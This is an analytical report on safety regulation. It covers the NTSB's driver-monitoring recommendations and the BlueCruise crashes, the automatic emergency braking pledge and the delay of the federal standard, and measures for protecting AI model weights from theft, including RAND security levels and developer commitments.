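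The NTSB's main response on monitoring was recommendation H-26-4, which the NTSB (2026) sent to NHTSA in a letter of 14 April. It asks NHTSA to require a driver monitoring system in every new passenger vehicle capable of Level 2 automation. The system would have to do at least three things:

- warn about short glances away that add up over a longer period
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, such as a phone
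- give its first and later warnings soon enough to keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible, using more than one kind of signal.

A companion recommendation, H-26-5, asks Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

Ford promised only to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Its statement, which ArcaMax quoted, called alcohol a key factor and stressed that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both points are partly fair. The system worked as Ford had designed it, but the NTSB criticized the design. In the San Antonio crash, the impaired person was the driver of the stopped Honda, and the NTSB ruled out intoxication in the Ford's driver. According to Shepardson's Reuters report on the hearing, Homendy said that the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

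The crashes do not prove that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Dnistran reported in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (December 2026) that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with it. No one can calculate a reliable death rate from that figure, partly because carmakers do not learn of every crash that involves these systems. The NTSB regarded Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor as an improvement on a torque sensor alone. The crashes lend some support to Musk's view that eye tracking can be ineffective, but the NTSB proposed a stricter timer and a better view of the driver, not a return to the torque sensor alone.

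### Nine years of recommendations

The NTSB had been asking for better monitoring since its investigation of the Williston crash. The table lists its requests and their results.

| Year | What the NTSB asked for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carmakers should find a better way than steering torque to tell whether drivers are engaged | By 2026 the NTSB rated the responses of five makers acceptable and one unacceptable |
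| 2020 | NHTSA and SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation, should develop performance standards for monitoring systems | NHTSA carried out research but set no standard, and SAE International never replied |
| 2020 | NHTSA should then require systems that meet the standards | No requirement |
| 2026 | NHTSA should require systems that meet three minimum conditions (H-26-4) | NHTSA said it would review the recommendations |

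Carmakers changed more than the regulator did after Williston. Ford, for example, was not among the six carmakers that the NTSB addressed, because it did not yet sell Level 2 cars. When it began selling them, it followed two of the NTSB's suggestions to the others by adding a camera and limiting hands-free driving to suitable roads.

In 2022 NHTSA included driver monitoring in a five- and ten-year plan for its crash-rating programme. The NTSB objected that such systems were "far from novel technologies" and that other countries already rated them. At a July 2025 meeting, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest in working on standards, but that the agency had enough expertise to write them alone. NHTSA presented some early research that November.

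Despite this record, the NTSB in March 2026 closed both of its 2020 recommendations to NHTSA as "acceptable action" because the research was continuing, and replaced them with H-26-4. An agency can evidently satisfy the NTSB for years by studying a safeguard. The research may be necessary, since a badly written standard could impose the wrong timer on every car, as the federal airbag test imposed the wrong level of force. But NHTSA has not had to say what result would be enough for it to act.

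### Europe's rule and ratings

Since July 2024, the European Union (EU) has required new types of car to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The rule has covered all new cars since July 2026. It applies whether or not the car has partial automation, and it also applies during manual driving. The two-year gap let carmakers keep selling existing models while they redesigned them.

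A safety rating went further than the law in some respects. Euro NCAP, a voluntary European programme that awards cars up to five stars, requires a camera that tracks the eyes for its top rating. The NTSB compared its criteria with the BlueCruise system in the crashed cars:

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
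| Several short looks away | No warning | Warning when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the wheel | Not detected near the top of the wheel | System must detect it in several positions |

None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset Euro NCAP's count. The comparison is slightly unfair to Ford, because the criteria are from an October 2025 protocol and the cars were 2022 models. But Euro NCAP's intentions were already public in 2018, when Roy wrote that it had made driver monitoring a primary safety standard for 2020 and warned that Tesla would probably lose its five-star rating without it. The United States has no equivalent. Homendy complained that a car there can earn five stars without any technology to prevent collisions.

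The European Commission estimated that the whole package of vehicle rules that includes the distraction warning would save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, but that figure covers many other devices. A rough calculation with American figures shows how much a camera would have to achieve to be worth its price. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, or roughly 140 for every million registered vehicles. If cars last 15 years, a million of them account for about 2,000 deaths. The US government values a prevented death at about $13 million. On that basis:

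| Cost per car | Cost for a million cars | Deaths the cameras must prevent | Share of the 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 million | 8 | 0.4% |
| $630 | $630 million | 48 | 2.4% |

The $100 price is Roy's upper limit for several cameras on sale in 2018, and the $630 price is his retail figure for Cadillac's parts. NHTSA attributes about 20 percent of crashes to the driver's state, including distraction, fatigue and drinking, according to GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024). If the same share applies to deaths, a $100 camera would pay for itself by preventing one in fifty of the deaths linked to the driver's state, and a $630 system would have to prevent about one in eight. The calculation leaves out injuries, and including them would make the cameras look better. It also leaves out the cost of software and the annoyance of false alarms,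 and it assumes that drivers leave the system on.

False alarms are a serious objection to a rule that covers every car. Euro NCAP's long reset makes them harder to avoid, because several quick looks at mirrors or side roads can add up. Drivers of partly automated cars get help with driving in return for being monitored, but drivers who are steering manually get only the warnings, and those who come to distrust the warnings may ignore an important one. The American backlash against the seat belt interlock in 1974 shows how quickly an annoying safety device can lose political support.

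People also object to a camera that points at them whenever they drive. EU law tries to address this by barring these systems from recording continuously or passing their data to anyone else. The worry has some basis in the American cases. BlueCruise stored a photograph of each driver taken just before the crash, and Ford requires drivers to agree to share data when they first turn the system on, though they can opt out later. Investigators used the same records to work out what had gone wrong. A rule can require a warning without requiring the car to keep pictures, but investigators then learn less.

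### Law, ratings or cheaper sensors

Law can't explain the first cameras, because GM sold one in 2017, and Ford and Tesla were both using them in 2021, three years before the European rule began to apply. Cheaper sensors don't explain them well either. GM chose a system whose parts cost hundreds of dollars, while Tesla declined a touch sensor that cost less than $10. Prices still mattered, because cheaper cameras are easier to require in every small car.

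The early adopters most likely installed the camera because it let them sell hands-free driving. Ford charges a subscription for hands-free driving after a free period. This fits the pattern in which competition speeds up safeguards that bring in sales and delays those that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

Law and ratings have had more influence on the next step, putting cameras in cars where they don't support a feature that buyers want. GM extended its system in some 2025 models to warn distracted drivers even when Super Cruise is off, and said it was anticipating "upcoming regulations and market trends". The extended system counts how often a driver looks away within 30 seconds, much as Euro NCAP's test does. GM also described a function that detects drowsiness, but on selected vehicles in markets outside the United States, such as Australia. A company's own explanation is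 weak evidence of its motives, but GM had little reason to invent regulatory pressure when it could have taken full credit for the change.

Buyer demand also did little to make the cameras strict. Anyone can see whether a car drives hands-free, but hardly anyone choosing a Mach-E could have known that a 0.2-second glance would reset its timer. Expert ratings gave buyers limited help. Consumer Reports began rating Level 2 systems in 2023 and IIHS in 2024. Both judged BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, but they disagreed about some other cars. Ford had little commercial reason to make its timer stricter, since that would have annoyed its customers to protect people in other cars. In the United States, a minimum performance standard for the cameras would therefore probably do more than a rule that only required cars to have them.

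## Automatic emergency braking: a promise kept and a rule postponed

In 2016, American carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) in nearly all their new cars. They did so before any federal rule required it, even though nobody could have fined them for breaking the promise. This is the best evidence against the view that firms add safety features only when the law requires them. But when NHTSA required a much more capable version in 2024, the industry sued, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to comply.

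### How a car decides to brake

An AEB system watches the road ahead with a camera, a radar or both. Software estimates how far away an object is and how fast the car is closing on it. In the text of the 2024 rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes three responses:

1. If a collision seems imminent, the car warns the driver.
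2. If the driver does nothing, the car applies the brakes.
3. If the driver brakes too gently, the car brakes harder.

The braking itself uses the stability control and antilock brakes that modern cars already have. The difficulty is recognising an obstacle early enough. Suppose hard braking on a dry road slows a car by 8 metres per second every second. If *v* is the car's speed and *a* is this rate of slowing, the car needs a distance of *v*² ÷ (2*a*) to stop, and must start braking at least *v* ÷ (2*a*) seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle.

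| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 26 feet | 0.7 seconds before impact |
| 50 mph | 102 feet | 1.4 seconds before impact |
| 62 mph | 158 feet | 1.7 seconds before impact |

At 62 mph, the system must reliably identify an obstacle from about six times as far away as at 25 mph. It must also brake before it is clear whether the driver will swerve. A swerving driver needs roughly 0.9 seconds to move a car's width sideways, whatever the speed. At 25 mph, the system can therefore wait until it is too late to swerve, but at 50 mph it must brake while the driver still has half a second to start swerving and avoid the obstacle.

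Early braking also means more false alarms. A steel plate in the road or a gap between two parked cars can register on radar as an obstacle. Needless hard braking on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash. Bosch, a parts supplier, told NHTSA that at about 47 mph it became hard to combine data from several sensors reliably in time to avoid an obstacle.

Darkness makes pedestrians harder for a camera to see, and about 77 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark.

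### The 2016 pledge

In March 2016, IIHS and NHTSA announced a voluntary commitment by 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market. They promised AEB on at least 95 percent of their vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and on at least 95 percent of all those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the last of them, Stellantis, had met the second target. Only five of the 20 sell vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, a group that includes large pickups and vans. The pledge set no separate target for this group, so a maker could have left AEB off many of its heavy pickups if it sold enough lighter vehicles with AEB.

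The pledge required only modest braking. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore approach a target at 25 mph, hit it at 15 mph and pass. A crash at 15 mph is still much milder, with 36 percent of the energy of one at 25 mph, because energy depends on the square of the speed. But roads with a limit of 25 mph or less accounted for only about 1 percent of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019. The pledge also did not cover pedestrians.

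Even so, AEB has prevented many crashes. IIHS estimates, in figures cited by NHTSA, that it reduces crashes into the vehicle ahead by 50 percent and, where the system can detect pedestrians, reduces crashes with them by 25 to 27 percent.

The pledge also worked quickly. About 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB, seven years before the original compliance date of the federal standard. However, the standard requires far more than the pledge did, and a rule as modest as the pledge might have taken effect much sooner. European law made AEB standard in 2022, at about the time the American pledge fell due, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023). The pledge may also have made a federal rule seem less urgent, though nobody can say when NHTSA would have acted without it.

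A better comparison for AEB is with stability control and reversing cameras, which reached about 70 percent of vehicles while NHTSA promoted them only through its ratings, the New Car Assessment Program. AEB had both the ratings and the pledge, and reached 90 percent. The pledge probably helped, although buyers may also have liked AEB more than the other two features.

Several things made this promise easier to keep than most. Almost every competitor had signed it, so no maker had to bear the cost alone. The technology was already on sale, and the required performance matched a grade in an existing IIHS test. AEB also protects the buyer's own car from minor crashes that are common and expensive. Outsiders could also check whether a maker had fitted it. Stellantis, for example, reported its final figures in a public government docket.

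Many makers later went beyond the pledge. IIHS began rating pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added night tests. In 2024 it introduced a higher-speed test with a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets, as well as a car. IIHS credits these tests with part of the improvement, which is plausible, though it is assessing the effect of its own tests.

### What the 2024 standard requires

Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA used its existing powers to add pedestrian detection, and issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in spring 2024, with a compliance date of 1 September 2029. Small manufacturers got an extra year.

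| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 50 mph |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too gently | No requirement | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact at up to 40 mph, depending on the test, including in the dark |
| Share of new vehicles | 95 percent | All |

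The often-quoted 62 mph therefore applies only when the driver is also braking. Outside the tests, the system must at least apply the brakes for a vehicle ahead at any speed up to 90 mph. The two BlueCruise crashes happened at over 70 mph in the dark. The NTSB judged that the AEB in those Fords probably couldn't handle such conditions, but that the new standard addresses them. At that speed, the standard would have required the cars to brake, but not to stop in time. The Fords also allowed drivers to turn AEB off. The standard bans any switch whose only purpose is to do that, except in police vehicles.

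NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or about $23 for each of the roughly 15 to 16 million new light vehicles Americans buy annually. Most of that is for software, because NHTSA expected only 5 percent of vehicles to need another sensor. The figure covers only improvements to the AEB that cars already have.

NHTSA expected the standard to save 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles. About two-thirds of the people saved (238) would be pedestrians. Even at the less favourable of NHTSA's two discount rates, the benefits are 17 times the cost. The cost would have to reach almost $400 a vehicle to exceed the benefits.

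### How close cars came

NHTSA tested six models from 2023 and 2024 against its proposed requirements. The table shows the highest speed at which each model avoided contact. In the stopped-car test, a speed counts only if the model avoided contact in every run without help from the driver. The pedestrian tests were run in the dark with dipped headlights.

| Model | Stopped car, daylight | Standing pedestrian, dark | Pedestrian walking along the road, dark |
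|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 50 mph | 34 mph | 40 mph |
| Mazda CX-90 | 37 mph | 34 mph | 37 mph |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 31 mph | 31 mph | 37 mph |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 31 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| Nissan Pathfinder | 31 mph | 12 mph | None |
| BMW iX | None | 34 mph | 25 mph |
| *Required* | *50 mph* | *34 mph* | *40 mph* |

The Corolla, one of the cheaper cars, did best. It avoided the pedestrian in every test and failed only when the car it was following at 50 mph braked hard, touching the target at about 2 to 3 mph in three of five runs. The BMW passed that test every time, but it hit the stopped car in some runs at each speed from 6 to 31 mph, almost without slowing. With a stronger regenerative braking setting, it avoided the stopped car in every run up to 50 mph. Each of the hardest tests was passed by at least one car, but no car passed them all reliably.

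Headlights mattered a great deal. With full beam, all six cars avoided the standing pedestrian at 34 mph.

NHTSA concluded that automakers were "already coming close". When it issued the rule, its deputy administrator called the technology "mature enough to require" and expected many vehicles to comply early, according to a press release that CleanTechnica (2024) reprinted.

### The industry's objections

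Carmakers said they supported AEB but not the no-contact requirement. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the requirement impracticable and warned of more false braking. Honda said it would have to redesign its systems completely, and that at higher speeds the systems would have to brake before they could reliably recognise obstacles. Several carmakers preferred to avoid contact at low speeds and only reduce the force of a crash at high ones, much as European rules allow.

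The suppliers ZF and Aptiv thought the requirement was impracticable, while two other suppliers, Luminar and Adasky, said existing technology could meet it. Luminar and Adasky sell advanced sensors, so they stood to gain from a demanding rule.

NHTSA kept the requirement but gave automakers more time. It had proposed three years for most of the rule and four for the hardest pedestrian tests in the dark, then allowed about five years for everything. The Alliance, Honda, Nissan and Mitsubishi had asked for seven years or more. NHTSA relied on the 1972 airbag judgment, which had upheld technology-forcing rules, to justify a standard that no car yet met in full.

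In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA made only small changes that November. The Alliance's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. On 17 January 2025, three days before the change of government, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to examine the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2025). In February, the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed. In March 2026, the government told the court that it was preparing a two-year extension.

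### From 2029 to 2031

On 24 November 2026, eight days before IIHS announced that carmakers had fulfilled the pledge, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date to September 2031. NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled, but the public has 60 days to comment and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

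NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and said that more time would prevent a "premature rollout". Its announcement did not include figures from the tests or name the models. NHTSA also asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so it may change the requirements as well as the date.

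Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, pointed out that the 2024 rule gave makers more than five years to comply, with almost three remaining, and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The second point is weak because most of those systems only had to meet the pledge. The group also found it odd that the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. But driverless cars usually carry many more sensors than a family car, so their braking shows what is possible without showing that a family car could match it cheaply.

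By NHTSA's estimates, two more years of delay could result in up to 724 deaths and almost 49,000 injuries over the lifetimes of the vehicles sold in that period, and save the industry up to $708 million. The true numbers would be lower because some models will meet the standard early. The estimates also assume that the systems work as well on the road as the tests require.

### Cheap promise or premature standard?

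One explanation for this history is that firms volunteer a cheap, modest safeguard and wait for the law to require a more demanding one. NHTSA thought that automakers had designed their 2020 models to meet the pledge and the agency's own ratings, neither of which tested braking for a stopped car at more than 25 mph. Yet three of the eleven models it tested from that period could avoid a stopped car at up to 45 mph, so better performance was possible. The benefits also fit this explanation, since the pledge mostly prevents damage that a buyer would notice, while most of the people the standard would save are pedestrians.

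Carmakers would be unlikely to fight so long over the official estimate of $23 a car if that were the whole cost. NHTSA may have underestimated the redesign work, as the carmakers argue. Carmakers may also fear false braking, because it brings complaints from their customers, whereas the pedestrians their cars fail to detect are usually not their customers. A carmaker with that fear would prefer a system that brakes too late to one that brakes too often, even if society would prefer the opposite.

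The other explanation is that NHTSA set a standard the technology could not yet meet. The erratic BMW results and the problems Bosch reported support this, and the airbag deaths show how much harm a badly chosen test can do. The 2025 tests are weaker support than they seem, because most 2025 models went on sale in 2024, the year NHTSA issued the final rule, and carmakers had largely designed them before they knew exactly what it would require. The tests show how far carmakers had gone without a binding standard, but they are little evidence of what carmakers could achieve by 2029. Since early 2025, carmakers have also had reason to expect a change in the rule, which weakened their incentive to prepare for it.

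The new date would be about seven years after the rule was issued, the minimum that the large makers requested in 2023. They may have been right about the engineering from the start. NHTSA could help settle whether makers need more time by publishing each model's 2025 results, including its rate of false braking. If the best cars still fail the hardest tests, makers have a good case for more time. If some ordinary cars pass without braking needlessly, the delay mainly protects makers that have fallen behind.

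Carmakers did not defer the modest version of AEB. For the demanding version, the evidence of deferral is strong only for the easier requirements. In NHTSA's daylight tests, all six cars avoided an adult crossing in front of the middle of the car when driven at up to 37 mph, but only three managed that speed when the adult was nearer the car's edge. Bosch thought the requirements up to 37 mph were achievable on the original timetable and had suggested introducing the standard in steps, but NHTSA chose a single date for everything. The proposed extension would therefore postpone every requirement, including those that many cars can already meet.

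## Protecting AI model weights from theft

Outsiders find it much harder to check how well an AI company guards its *model weights* than to check whether a car brakes for a dummy on a test track. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Good security habits will stop most ordinary criminals, but stopping a determined government requires special buildings, hardware and staff that take years to assemble.

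### What a thief gains and who bears the loss

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from a non-profit American research institute, cites reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying for the training and doing the research behind it. To use the model, the thief needs only computers to run it on and knowledge of its structure, which the weights might reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. At that rate, the $78 million saved on training would pay for GPT-4 to write more than 11 trillion words.

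The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can turn customers away, watch for misuse and use classifiers to block dangerous requests. The classifiers are separate programs and are not part of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document of that name, describes one set of weights that Anthropic offered under two names. Claude Fable 5 was on general release with broad blocking, while Claude Mythos 5 was limited to invited organisations because it was so good at cyberattacks. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

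A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, but it loses secrecy, and perhaps customers if the thief sells a cheaper version. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in early 2024. A few months after its leak, Meta gave away the weights of its next model, so it evidently did not value secrecy much. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose more because they earn their money by selling access. But if a foreign intelligence service used a stolen model to attack power grids, neither company would lose customers to it, and the people without electricity would bear the harm. Because that harm is an external cost, Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending does not apply.

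A developer also can't patch a stolen copy. The copy loses some of its value to the thief as newer models overtake it, but a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each *security level* describes a system that can probably stop the matching class of attackers.

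| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack | Kinds of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One skilled person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary office security, such as prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good industry practice, applied consistently |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and tools that let staff use the weights without copying them |
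| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million | Several independent layers of defence, strict isolation of the weights, close checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Purpose-built hardware and buildings, isolated networks, thoroughly vetted staff |

SL5 is meant to stop attackers with a thousand times the budget of those SL3 is meant to stop, so a company that has reached SL3 is much less than three-fifths of the way to SL5.

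The upper security levels are also the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about what states could do, partly because most major state operations never become public. Even several American intelligence agencies have lost secrets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines SL5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

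### What can wait and what cannot

A company can adopt many of the SL3 measures late and fairly cheaply. It can shorten the list of people with access, delete spare copies of the weights, and require a second person to approve each use, all without constructing a new building.

The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Copying out a two-terabyte file would take under six hours at 100 megabytes a second but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic lists such a limit among its controls. The limit is easiest to apply if the network isolates those machines, and it is simpler to plan a network that way than to rearrange it later.

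The highest security levels require measures that a company can't add in a few weeks, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted except while it is computing an answer. SecurityWeek, reporting on the RAND study in 2024, wrote that such measures could take five years to put in place. RAND also thought it was "currently not feasible" to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers.

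Thiergart and colleagues have since tried to turn SL5 into a specification, with 43 controls based on the US government's standard catalogue. They aim for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, because companies have to plan them years in advance. A taskforce at the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, is working on how to reach SL5 without losing too much productivity. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has called for a national effort to reach SL5.

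A data centre designed for SL5 but not yet run at that level would be safety capacity, like New York's seat belt anchorages. A company that doesn't design its data centres for SL5 may later face an expensive retrofit or have to rebuild them.

Even SL5 would not keep everything secret. In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how used to build models. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain than weights. A thief who had only the insights would still have to pay to train a model.

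### Where developers stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the dangers, and that the law should make them do more.

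Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since outside reviewers can miss both a company's defences and its weaknesses, but Anthropic's own account suggests much the same security level. Its ASL-3 security standard is designed to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company that only met ASL-3 would be a little below SL3. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers that ASL-3 excludes.

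Anthropic also expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Stricter customer checks and other safeguards against misuse also make theft more attractive by closing other routes to the models, which increases the need for better security.

There is less public information about OpenAI. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. According to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, they took over two employees' accounts in July to do it. A company can guard its weights more closely than its private code. Still, a start-up did this with a commercially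 available AI model, and a state has far more resources.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that both companies have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Security was also part of the reason Anthropic delayed training that month.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their own systems first.

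A handful of people in a private online chat group were using Anthropic's Mythos model the same day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

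The company's August risk report probably describes the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling firms, which prepare and grade training material, exploited a flaw in a platform to get a key to several models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. It then contained the access within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

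That speed was possible only because the contractors were using a model on machines that Anthropic controlled. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have switched the model off. The incident provides little evidence of how well Anthropic protects the weights themselves, but it shows how a restricted release can fail through a supplier. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people were likely to have access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, which is possible, but the incident is not evidence of it.

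### What developers promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, but they set no standard or date. These three companies later linked their security to *capability triggers*, levels of AI ability at which a stronger safeguard should be in place. The table uses the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

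| Developer | What the model can do | Security promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better |
| Anthropic | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least as strong as ASL-3; about SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic | Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Research projects on much stronger security; about SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
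| Google DeepMind | Several triggers, the highest being AI research with almost no human involvement | Recommendations rising from about SL2 to about SL4 |
| OpenAI | Reach its "High" capability level | Its own "High" standard, which does not specify the attackers it should stop |
| OpenAI | Reach its "Critical" capability level | A standard that it had still to write |

None of the companies promises SL5 in these entries, and each allows for competitors that do less. Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if other developers match them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following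 its industry-wide recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

An AI company can't easily prove how secure it is, because detailed evidence would help attackers, so each company can suspect the others of cutting corners on security. Outside auditors with access to internal systems could reduce that suspicion.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

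Anthropic's promises have the fullest public record, partly because it publishes a dated log of changes to its policy. Other companies may have changed their policies with less publicity, so Anthropic's longer record is not evidence that it has done worse.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first policy promises a fuller list of ASL-3 security measures once RAND's report is out | |
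| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes planned measures, five months after the report, and calls them non-binding | Late and only partly met |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 excludes more kinds of insider from ASL-3 | Narrowed |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Met in its narrower form |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry | Narrowed |
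| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic reports that it has launched its planned research projects on stronger security | Met |

On 14 May 2025, eight days before its ASL-3 security standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard had to protect against. It called the change a minor revision of a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined broadly enough to include anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process the weights. These people have some of the best opportunities to steal the weights, as would an outsider who hijacked one of their accounts. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic could not meet the old requirement in time, although the company did not say so.

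The 2026 change matters more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It says that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on leading models.

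Here one of the participants is describing the same prisoner's dilemma that the two carmakers faced. The new policy is more candid than a promise the company did not expect to keep. But the old promise pressured Anthropic to have its security ready in time, because otherwise it would have had to stop. Under the new policy, if its security is late, Anthropic has to explain itself in a public report but can carry on.

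### What strong security costs

Protecting weights also takes up researchers' time. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, bans unapproved software, and runs hourly identity checks on staff with special privileges on its cloud systems. At higher security levels, fewer people could work with the weights, and an isolated network would cut researchers off from outside tools.

Computing also becomes more expensive. A company that uses only highly secure data centres has fewer suppliers, and it may have to wait for capacity while a less careful rival rents whatever is available. Special hardware adds to the price, and encryption can slow the machines down.

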